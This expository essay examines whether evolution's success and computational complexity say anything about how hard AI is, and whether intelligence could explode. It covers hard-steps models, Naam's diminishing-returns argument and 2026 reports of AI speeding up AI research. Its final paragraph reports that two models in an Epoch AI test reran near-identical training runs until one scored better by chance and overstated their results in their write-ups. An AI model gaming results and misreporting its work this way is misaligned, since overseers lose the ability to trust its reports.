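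Evolution may also make some landscapes easier to search. When the immune system refines its antibodies against an infection, the cells usually stop improving within days, after only six to eight changes to their DNA. Kaznatcheev warns against treating this as typical, because special enzymes raise the mutation rate of the antibody genes about a millionfold, and evolution has probably shaped that landscape so that good antibodies are quick to find. If evolution made brains easier to improve in a similar way, the later part of its search for intelligence was easier than the early part.

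### Finding something new

So far we have assumed there is always a slope to climb. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how long evolution takes to discover a new function. In their basic model, a DNA sequence does something useful only if it is close enough to a particular target sequence. Everywhere else the fitness landscape is flat, so mutations spread or disappear by chance.

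Random mutations tend to move a sequence away from the target. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 letters is wrong in just ten places. Of every 100 random mutations, on average 99 hit a correct letter and spoil it. One hits a wrong letter, and since that letter can change into three others, it becomes correct only a third of the time. Harmful changes therefore outnumber helpful ones by about 300 to one. The two balance only when three-quarters of the letters are wrong, as in a typical random sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected time to find the target region grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, unless the region is wide enough to include sequences with that many wrong letters. This is true even if the region contains exponentially many sequences and the search starts only a few steps outside it.

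Several obvious remedies for a slow search fail. If the starting point is far from the target, a polynomial number of separate populations searching at once almost certainly won't find it in polynomial time. Mixing genes through sex speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the genetic sequence. Even a large number of randomly scattered targets, each surrounded by a slope that selection can climb, may not be enough.

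As a remedy, Chatterjee and colleagues propose a "regeneration process", which keeps restarting the search from nearby. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the copy is free to change while the original keeps working. Suppose the copies start two letters away from a new function in a sequence of 1,000 letters. The chance that the first two mutations are both correct is about one in 4.5 million. Most copies drift away and never return, but with several million copies, one will probably succeed. A sequence twice as long requires four times as many copies, so the number required grows polynomially with length.

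The starting sequence must be close to the target. If it were ten letters away instead of two, hitting the target directly would take about 10²⁸ copies. The theory therefore supports the common view that evolution mostly adapts what it already has. It also allows for functions so common among random sequences that evolution needn't start near a sequence that has them. Biochemists have, for example, searched large collections of random sequences and found RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions.

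If selection rewards partial success, the search is short, as it was for the 1,000-bit target in the previous section. Formulas in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) show how much the order of the steps matters. Suppose 100 letters are wrong, selection keeps every correct letter, and each wrong letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of becoming correct. Evolution then needs about 100,000 generations if the letters have to become correct in one fixed order, but about 5,200 if they can do so in any order.

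This doesn't contradict Chatterjee and colleagues, whose exponential times come from landscapes that are mostly flat. The landscape of intelligence probably had slopes. A simple nervous system is useful to a worm, and a somewhat better one is useful to a fish, so selection could favor improvements for much of the way. Some components may still have required a search across flat regions. We can't learn from the theorems how many of those components there were, or how far each was from something that already existed.

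### Did evolution do the hard thinking?

How hard evolution's task was also matters to cognitive scientists. Choosing the best action is intractable in general, and the tractable cognition thesis holds that people can't be solving an intractable problem. Several schools of thought reply that evolution has equipped us with shortcuts. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) object that this explanation may only move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution.

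They examine three theories. According to resource rationality, people make the best use of limited computing power by weighing the quality of a decision against the time and effort it takes, and evolution has already found good ways of doing so. In the adaptive toolbox theory, which Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed, the mind has a collection of simple heuristics. For example, a person asked which of two cities is larger may pick the one they have heard of. Evolution is supposed to have matched the heuristics to the situations in which they work. Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists entirely of specialised parts, such as one for noticing when somebody cheats.

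Rich and colleagues define evolution's task as a computational problem. An instance lists the situations an animal may face, how it perceives them, the actions it can take, and a score from 0 to 1 for how good each action is in each situation. It also specifies the kind of mind allowed, a minimum average score, and a maximum cost. The problem is to find a mind of that kind that reaches the minimum score without exceeding the maximum cost.

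The permitted kinds of mind correspond to the three theories. A toolbox must be fast and use only a few pieces of the available information. Each module must also ignore most of the information, and the number of modules is limited so that evolution can't supply a separate one for every situation. For resource-rational minds, different designs use different amounts of resources. The problem is provably NP-hard in all three cases, even when a mind's actions need only be good enough on average.

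For example, an animal that could attend to only ten of 100 possible cues would have about 17 trillion sets of ten to choose from. A cue that is worthless alone may be valuable in combination with another. The proofs are needed to show that no clever method avoids this kind of search in every case.

By contrast, finding a mind that always chooses the action with the highest expected value is tractable. A short, fixed program can choose that action by trying every possibility, so evolution would only have to supply the program. But an animal that used it would take so long to decide where to look for food that it would starve, and Rich and colleagues acknowledge that such minds might be impossible to evolve for other reasons. The comparison shows a trade-off between how hard it is to design an animal's mind and how hard it is for the animal to choose an action.

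The hardness results hold for the worst case. An instance can contain any situations and payoffs, so if P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a fast method that equips animals well for every possible environment. Animals on Earth evolved in particular environments, where food, predators and companions behave in fairly regular ways. If those environments are easy instances, evolution could have found good heuristics without solving the general problem. The Ingenia Theorem has the same gap, between arbitrary data and human behaviour.

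Solving the formal problem also requires more than natural selection has to achieve. A method that solves it must reach the specified score whenever some permitted mind can. A species only has to survive alongside its competitors, which it may do with heuristics that fall well below any standard we would choose in advance.

Rich and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest that the world may be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present tasks that minds can solve, and perhaps friendly to evolution as well. They would also bet that evolution did only part of the work and left animals to adjust their own strategies as they go. They can fairly ask anyone who says that evolution supplied the right heuristics to explain what made those heuristics possible to find. But the theorems are not evidence that good heuristics were hard to evolve in the environments that existed.

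### Improvement without a peak

Biologists have followed one population of *E. coli* for more than 50,000 generations in a constant laboratory environment, and it has continued to become slightly fitter. Kaznatcheev takes this as a sign that the bacteria haven't reached a fitness peak, but allows that they might be moving from one easily reached peak to the next. He would like biologists to say organisms are "adapting to" their surroundings instead of "adapted for" them.

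A population can become much fitter and still be many steps from a fitness peak. Suppose its fitness can rise at most a billionfold, and that it adopts a mutation that raises fitness by at least 1% whenever one is available. After 2,083 such steps, its fitness would have risen a billionfold, so by then it must reach a point where no single mutation would raise its fitness by as much as 1%, whatever the shape of the fitness landscape. An exponentially long climb can still lie ahead, but most of its steps will raise fitness by less than 1%.

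This guarantee covers only the next mutation. The population may still be far below the highest peak, or may have run out of useful mutations while its members were no cleverer than worms. How far the large gains go depends on the landscape, and a theorem about worst cases can't settle that for brains. But natural selection didn't have to reach a peak to produce human minds. It needed a series of improvements that led as far as us, whether or not the series could continue.

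## Could the evolution of intelligence have been a lucky accident?

The argument from evolution relies on a sample of one planet. Natural selection produced human-level minds on Earth, but intelligent beings always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in a trillion. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can only find themselves where observers exist. A survey of lottery winners has the same flaw, since everyone in it has won, whatever the odds were.

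In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this objection by comparing two scenarios. In the first, workable algorithms for intelligence are common, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the earliest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level minds. In the second, such algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such minds. Every civilisation in either scenario can truthfully say that evolution produced its ancestors. In the second, though, engineers trying to repeat evolution's success with one planet's worth of trials would almost certainly fail.

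### A thousand planets

Suppose 1,000 planets have life. Intelligence evolves on 500 of them under the easy hypothesis and on one under the hard hypothesis. We start out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely.

We are asking the question on Earth because intelligence evolved here, and observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet under either hypothesis. Earth is therefore not a planet picked at random. If it were, it would have a 50% chance of producing intelligence on the easy hypothesis and a 0.1% chance on the hard one, and our existence would favour the easy hypothesis by 500 to 1.

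Philosophers disagree about how to reason from your own existence. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who exist. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers, in proportion to how many observers they imply.

| Reasoning | Easy | Hard | Odds for easy |
|---|---|---|---|
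| Earth is a random planet with life | 50% produce intelligence | 0.1% produce intelligence | 500 to 1 |
| Self-sampling | All observers find that intelligence evolved | All observers find that intelligence evolved | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 500 civilisations find this | One civilisation finds this | 500 to 1 |

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference between self-sampling and self-indication with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms. Self-sampling makes heads and tails equally likely, while self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely. You then learn that your room number is ten or lower. That is true of everyone after heads but of only 1% of people after tails, so both methods shift the odds towards heads by a factor of 100. Self-sampling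 now gives odds of 100 to 1 for heads, while self-indication gives even odds.

Self-indication supports the evolutionary argument almost too strongly. It multiplies the odds against the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so even biological evidence that favoured that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would make no difference. It also requires anyone who gives any credence to an infinite universe full of observers like us to be certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom note that we evolved late in Earth's history and see no aliens, which would both be surprising if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere. Combined with these observations, self-indication allows the evolution of intelligence to be some orders of magnitude harder than one success per solar system, but not astronomically harder.

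A weakness of self-sampling is that the answer can depend on who counts as an observer. Even under self-sampling, extreme luck is plausible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, and cosmologists don't know whether it is. If the universe had only 10²⁴ planets, a success rate of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would almost certainly leave it without observers, so our existence would be strong evidence against that rate.

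People who accept the self-indication assumption can already dismiss the objection. Everyone else needs evidence that could have turned out differently even though observers exist, like the room number in the story.

### Clever animals that are not our ancestors

Observers need only one line of descent that leads to them, so the selection effect can't explain convergent evolution, in which the same ability also appears in other lines.

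The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses can remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Dolphins also have complex brains and advanced abilities, but without hands or trunks they may be poorly equipped to develop technology.

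If the step from a worm's nervous system to a tool-using brain took 560 billion years on average, our own ancestors could still have taken it by luck, and we would be here to find out. But any other given line would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of taking it within 560 million years. Several independent successes make such a long average wait very hard to believe.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that luck could still have played a part in several ways. A crow's brain may use methods that work well for crows but can't develop into anything like human thought, just as a chess program can beat every human without being a step towards a machine that understands language. The lineages that evolved intelligence also inherited features from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, yet all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which were already present in the animals'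 common ancestor. Some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may have made later intelligence possible in the same way, and that feature could have been extraordinarily improbable.

Neurons are an obvious candidate for a lucky step that intelligent lineages shared. Shulman and Bostrom treat neurons as having evolved only once, though some biologists now argue that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. The lineages may also have shared lucky surroundings. For example, the asteroid that wiped out most dinosaurs created opportunities for both mammals and birds, although it is less likely to explain the intelligence of octopuses.

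None of these animals has reached the human level, so we can't infer from convergent evolution how hard it was to get from their level to ours. The first species to reach the human level may also prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user, and all other hominids are extinct. If so, most civilisations would be alone on their planets even if the last step was easy, and the lack of rivals on Earth is only weak evidence that human intelligence evolved by luck.

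### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which is similar to the total time the Sun will keep the planet habitable. Carter saw no reason for these times to be similar, because evolution and the ageing of stars are very different processes.

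If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and those that did would often do so fairly late in the time available, as Earth did. Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets have, which makes it rare.

He proposed that evolution had to complete several hard steps in order, each with an average waiting time longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates the consequences with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly every burglar fails, and we hear only from those who succeed. In one successful run, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours.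 The last three locks look equally difficult, although their averages differ by a factor of 100. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would have taken a successful burglar about 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

The reason is that a rare event with a constant chance per year, if it happens during a period, is about equally likely to happen at any moment in it. When n hard steps all succeed within a window of length T, their dates are like n points scattered at random along a line. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of T/(n + 1), and the last piece is the time left after the final step.

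For example, suppose that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and that complex life has another billion years. Then T is 5.2 billion years and the time left is 1 billion, so n + 1 is about 5.2 and the best estimate is four hard steps. Carter assumed a total of ten billion years, which suggested only one or two. The estimate of four may now have to come down. Most earlier models predicted that land plants would run out of carbon dioxide in about a billion years, but *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) finds that they could survive for 1.6 to 1.86 billion. T would then be 5.8 to 6.06 billion years, and the best estimate would be two or three steps.

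Such estimates are rough, because random points are rarely evenly spaced. With 12 hard steps and the original window, the last step would still come at least a billion years before the end in about 8% of successful cases. With 100 steps, that would happen in about one successful case in two billion. Timing therefore rules out a history in which our ancestors needed a long series of extremely unlikely events.

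If four hard steps share a window of 5.2 billion years, the chance that the last two are less than six million years apart is about one in 200. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since.

But the spacing rule estimates only the number of hard steps, not how hard they were, just as the burglar's times can't distinguish a 10-hour lock from a million-year one. Some kinds of luck don't affect timing at all. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet with life, that only one design in a million can develop into a human-level brain, and that whichever design comes first keeps out the others. Almost every planet would then never evolve human-level intelligence, but on the few that did, nothing would look delayed. The rule may also count too few hard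 steps, because Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall argue in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that these steps can cluster together if catastrophes sometimes undo them.

### Were there any hard steps?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, chose up to four steps and estimated how long each would take on average, rather than estimating the number of steps. The four were the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language. They began by treating every order of magnitude from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years as equally likely for each step's average time. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history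 in which every step happened in time.

One version with all four steps gives an 89% probability that an Earth-like planet has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of producing intelligence. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so at those odds we are probably the only intelligent life in it.

Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions. Even without the fossil dates, the four-step model gave an 82% probability that intelligence has less than a 1% chance of arising on a planet like Earth. The dates make very fast steps unlikely, but they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of 10¹⁹ years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that only the starting assumptions determine how much weight such extreme waits receive, but they reply that nobody has good grounds for excluding them. Even to reach a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten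 chance, the four-step model would have to rule out average waits longer than about 16 billion years. This is a fair defence of taking rarity seriously, but it means that the 89% figure mostly reflects our ignorance of biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also note that self-indication would reverse their result.

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether any of the steps were hard. It offers explanations other than improbability for why the usual candidates seem to have happened only once.

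A trait may seem to have evolved only once because similar lineages died out. Algae and plants photosynthesise using structures descended from bacteria that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

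Another explanation is that the first lineage to succeed blocks the rest by taking the available resources or changing the environment. For instance, life may have started easily on the early Earth, but photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which would prevent life from starting the same way again.

Mills and colleagues also offer an explanation for Carter's coincidence. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. Humans may therefore have appeared late because Earth couldn't have supported them earlier. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they admit that the main candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts.

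Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. If no step could happen during periods adding up to Δ years, the expected date of the last one changes from nT/(n + 1) to (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). With a window of 5.7 billion years and delays totaling 1.5 billion, the best estimate falls from four steps to two or three. Watson suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the origin of eukaryotes, and the emergence of humans as candidates. Telescope observations may eventually test the first, since finding oxygen together with methane in other planets' atmospheres would suggest that it is common.

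Watson counts humans as an unlikely step because a technological species could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. But the long wait would also be unsurprising if such a species took 500 million years to evolve on average, which is not hard in Carter's sense. An average of 50 million years would make so long a wait very improbable. Earth's record is therefore good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't evolve quickly, but poor evidence about whether it was likely to evolve on a single planet at all.

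### An easy module and a hard module

Squark's post *Computation complexity of AGI design* uses luck to explain how evolution could have produced intelligence even if finding an intelligent program takes exponential time. Squark argues that evolution had an extremely small chance of success, but that in an infinite universe it succeeds somewhere anyway, and we necessarily live in one of those places.

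The post then has to explain why human intelligence seems to have appeared soon after our ancestors reached the level of chimpanzees. A hard step has an enormous expected wait, so it shouldn't follow so soon after the things it depends on. Squark therefore divides the mind into an easy module, E, which natural selection can improve in the ordinary way, and a hard module, H, a complex program that evolution could find only by luck. In this account, our ancestors long had an early version of E and a crude substitute for H that worked on a narrow range of problems. Then H appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and natural selection quickly adapted E to make use of it.

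This leads to the prediction that whatever H needed to be useful should have existed long before H arrived. Squark considers hands the best candidate for a recent requirement and dates them to about 100 million years ago. Squark estimates that trees will last another 600 million years, so H could have appeared at any time within a 700-million-year window. The chance of its appearing in the first 100 million years is one in seven, which is no great coincidence. Squark adds that mass extinctions roughly every 100 million years make a much longer wait unrealistic.

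The prediction is hard to test, because nobody knows what H is or what it requires. If H required a feature of ape brains that was only ten million years old, the same calculation would give a chance of less than 2%. If plants survive for another 1.86 billion years, as Graham and colleagues predict, the chance for hands also falls, from one in seven to about one in 20.

One commenter on the post objected that the abilities of dolphins, octopuses and birds leave only a narrow range in which the hard step could have occurred. Another doubted that the difficult part lay between chimpanzees and humans. Computers could already beat people at chess and schedule deliveries, which chimpanzees can't do, but they struggled to recognise objects in a jungle or control a body, which wolves can do. This suggested that getting from a worm to a chimpanzee was the harder part. Squark replied that the existence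 of a hard step was more certain than its location.

A third commenter argued that even if evolution found the recipe for a brain by accident, every embryo follows it, so engineers could study how a few tens of thousands of genes produce a thinking being and copy the process. Squark accepts in the post that reverse engineering the brain could work, and denies only that anyone could design H from scratch. Someone else proposed testing whether small genetic changes could give human-level intelligence to a clever animal only distantly related to us. If they could, it would be hard to believe that H is very improbable. Nobody has done this experiment, and it would raise serious ethical problems.

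Squark also wrote in the comments that AI was failing at creative tasks such as proving mathematical theorems. This was reasonable at the time, but AI systems have since settled several famous open problems in mathematics without a module copied from a human brain. A defender of the post could reply that these systems learned from human writing, which may have passed on much of what H does. If so, the conclusion is far less discouraging for engineers, who could benefit from evolution's luck without understanding the brain.

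The larger problem is that Squark's appeal to luck protects the conjecture about exponential time from the most obvious counterexample without providing independent evidence that intelligence is hard to find. If the conjecture is false, or if humans are low enough on the exponential curve, evolution didn't need such luck. Squark later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified" and recommended Shulman and Bostrom's paper, while disagreeing with its use of self-sampling and self-indication.

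### How much luck is left?

Luck in evolution would make intelligent software harder to write only if it occurred in the design of brains. The origin of life and of eukaryotes may have been astronomically improbable, in which case most planets would have no intelligent life, but a programmer doesn't need to reinvent the genetic code or the cell.

A lucky accident is unlikely to have been needed between simple nervous systems and the brains of crows and octopuses, unless their common ancestor already had some improbable feature that all of them needed. The evolution from apes to humans could have included about one hard step, and the timing doesn't limit how improbable that step was. Language is the most plausible candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky's view that human language depends on an ability other animals lack, which is to repeatedly combine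 two items into a new unit. If that ability required a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, it could have been extremely unlikely to evolve.

Mills and colleagues cite a comparison of animal intelligence that found "no higher cognitive abilities that are unique to humans" without precursors in other species. That suggests a more gradual path, though a small addition to existing abilities can still be hard to find. The biological evidence fits a last step that succeeds on most planets with clever animals, or on only one in a million. Under self-sampling, success on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is also possible, but no biological finding points to it. The main reason offered for luck on that scale is the unproven conjecture that minds take exponential time to find.

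## Does computational complexity limit how far machines can surpass us?

If engineers built a machine as good at AI research as they are, it could help design a better machine, which could help design an even better one. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Whether this happens depends on how quickly it gets harder to design better minds (the improving problem). Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in two blog posts in 2014 that it gets harder too quickly for an explosion.

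In a debate published as Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam says he is sure that machines can in principle become more intelligent than people. But he argues that being twice as smart as a human wouldn't let a machine make itself infinitely smart, because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Naam gives the example of chemists, who still struggle to model molecules even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Even their fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the molecule's size. If designing intelligence is like this, Naam writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself.

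### Working through Naam's numbers

The 70% follows if building a mind of level x takes x² units of work and a mind of level x can do x units. A mind of level 2 can then build one of level √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2. But by the same rule, the human team, at level 1, could only have built a machine of level 1, so the machine of level 2 would never have existed. Gwern adds that an AI with such poor prospects would copy itself instead, producing a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no work.

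Naam's second post has a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, that starts from a more sensible assumption, which is that a designer of level 1 can build a mind of level 2. If costs rise with the square, level 2 takes four units of work, so a designer of level 1 must be able to do four units and a designer of level x can do 4x. Its successor then has level 2√x, and the generations go like this:

1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83, …

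Each gain is smaller than the last, and the series never passes 4. A mind of level 4 can do 16 units of work, which is exactly the amount needed to build another mind of level 4. The same calculation gives very different ceilings if building a mind takes a different amount of work.

| Cost of building level x | Where the series levels off |
|---|---|
| x | Nowhere (it doubles every generation) |
| x^1.1 | 2,048 |
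| x^1.5 | 8 |
| x² | 4 |
| x³ | 2.8 |
| eˣ | 3.1 |

Naam is right that there is almost never a runaway if difficulty rises faster than x. But a series that levels off at 2,048 times the ability of the team that started it would not reassure many people. As Gwern points out, the arguments of Good and the other writers who predicted an explosion never required it to continue forever. These writers worried about where it would stop. The exponential case also ends up higher than the cubic one, because eˣ rises more slowly than x³ between levels 2 and 3. Knowing that difficulty rises exponentially tells us little over so short a range.

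The ceiling also depends on giving every generation the same hardware, and Naam says that the graph leaves out improvements in hardware over time. If the hardware instead doubles with each generation, and the work needed to design a successor still rises with the square of its level, intelligence eventually doubles every generation too. This is because doubling both a designer's level and its hardware quadruples the work it can do, which is enough to double its successor's level. If the work needed rises exponentially, the same doubling of hardware adds only about 0.7 of a level per generation, so growth is slow but never levels off. This matches Naam's remark in the debate that for NP-hard problems, exponentially more computing power brings roughly linear progress.

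Copying has a similar effect. If a thousand copies of a machine could pool their work without loss, the ceiling for squared computing requirements would rise from 4 to 4,000. Real teams lose a great deal to coordination, so the true figure would be lower. Copying is Hertling's main reply to Naam in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, an AI that at first needs 10,000 computers will need 100 after ten years and one after 20, so a single AI could be copied into a whole population. Hertling still agrees with Naam that machines won't improve themselves within days. His own reason is that an AI that has to test 1,000 ideas one after another, at 12 hours each for training and checks, needs 1.4 years for one round of improvements.

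Finally, the model puts intelligence on a single scale, defined in the graph as the ability to do AI research. The exponent then describes how much more work it takes to build a researcher that gets twice as much done. That is a factual matter, and no theorem in complexity theory determines its value. Naam relies on analogies with the travelling salesman problem, the simulation of quantum systems, some cases of protein folding, and drug development, where progress has been slowing exponentially. Drug development is the best of these because it is at least a kind of research. Protein folding has become an awkward example for him since 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. It did so by learning from known proteins, without solving the general problem.

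### The work that was supposed to remain

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, used computational complexity to argue that people will always have work. In his 2018 *Scientific American* article, *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, he recalls that NASA once employed people to do arithmetic by hand. Machines now do it billions of times faster, yet NASA's mathematicians and programmers far outnumber its human computers of the 1960s. Faster calculation made harder problems worth attempting, and someone had to devise efficient ways to tackle them. Since theorists have proved that some problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, Myhrvold concludes that people who can push back that boundary "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

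The history fairly describes what happened when machines could do only arithmetic. The theorems don't support the conclusion, because a problem that is hard for every computer is hard for people too. If nobody can solve it exactly, the work goes to whoever has the better approximate methods. Myhrvold cites chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements so far, and Gwern observes that these games are computationally hard in the same way that was supposed to keep mathematics out of reach of machines.

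### Gwern's reply

Gwern reconstructs the reasoning behind arguments that computational complexity will keep machines from far surpassing us, and thinks that every step is doubtful or false. The arguments start from the claim that most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The conclusion is that the best machine will solve only slightly larger cases than we do, for slightly larger rewards, which will make little difference in the long run.

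Hardness theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and the large tours, SAT solvers and game programs described earlier show how much is possible without exact answers or worst-case guarantees. Engineers can also change the problem to make it easier. A self-driving car that sees less well than a person can have laser sensors that no person could use, and a warehouse robot that gets lost can follow lines painted on the floor. A proven lower bound may also apply to only one kind of method. Any method that sorts n exam papers by comparing them in pairs needs about n log n comparisons, but if the marks are whole numbers out of 100, a teacher can sort the papers into 101 piles in n steps.

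The claim that the best machine will do only slightly better does not account for constant factors, which complexity theorists leave out on purpose. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and a machine can also acquire more hardware. But faster hardware hardly helps with a method that takes exponential time, so on the hardest tasks a better heuristic can help much more. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would limit digital computers and plausibly brains too, but that robots trying to defeat humanity would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

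Small advantages can also have large consequences. A sprinter can win by a hundredth of a second and take the whole prize. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest was 2,882. By the standard formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him in a single game and, if we ignore draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern finds the same pattern in animals. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat, but intelligence doesn't seem to have risen in proportion in either case. Humans came to dominate the planet even though each extra neuron apparently added less intelligence than the one before.

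These arguments refute the claim that complexity theory proves machines can't far surpass us, but they don't show that the returns to more intelligence stay high. Being slightly less wrong than a rival helps in the chess example because the players compete for one prize, but it is much less useful to someone trying to cure a disease. The comparison of brains covers one increase in size that helped, and the next might not. Gwern accepts that a real estimate would need a much more detailed analysis of how computing power translates into abilities, and abilities into economic or military results.

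### What does a gain in intelligence buy?

In the 2013 report on machines that improve themselves, Yudkowsky called the missing quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Suppose each 1% gain in research ability leads to a further gain of r%. If r is 0.5, the gains are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to about 2%. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, as in Naam's model, r is 0.5, since a designer 1% better builds a successor about 0.5% better.

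Yudkowsky left the question open and proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would prove that curve wrong. For more than ten years, people could only argue from analogies, such as the growth of brains or the progress of computer chips. AI systems have since started to do some AI research.

The largest reported effect comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration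 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour had to become for the pace of AI progress to double. Better models come from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms sped up, they had to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have become four to nine times as productive. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

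On these figures, ten times the labour produces twice the progress. Returns diminish steeply, as Naam would expect, but progress still accelerated because AI supplied labour that hiring could not have. For the acceleration to continue, each improvement in the models must raise their productivity by more than the next improvement requires. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But METR had only about a year of accelerated progress to examine, and the first few generations in Naam's squared case also look encouraging.

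### Can AI do research by itself?

Models appear less capable in tests of unaided research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI on whether models can invent a training method. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had been trained on the paper describing that method. Each model had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of processor time, but no internet access.

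GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for how much its version slowed training. It seems to have adapted methods it already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper did better but still didn't match its result, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also difficult for them.

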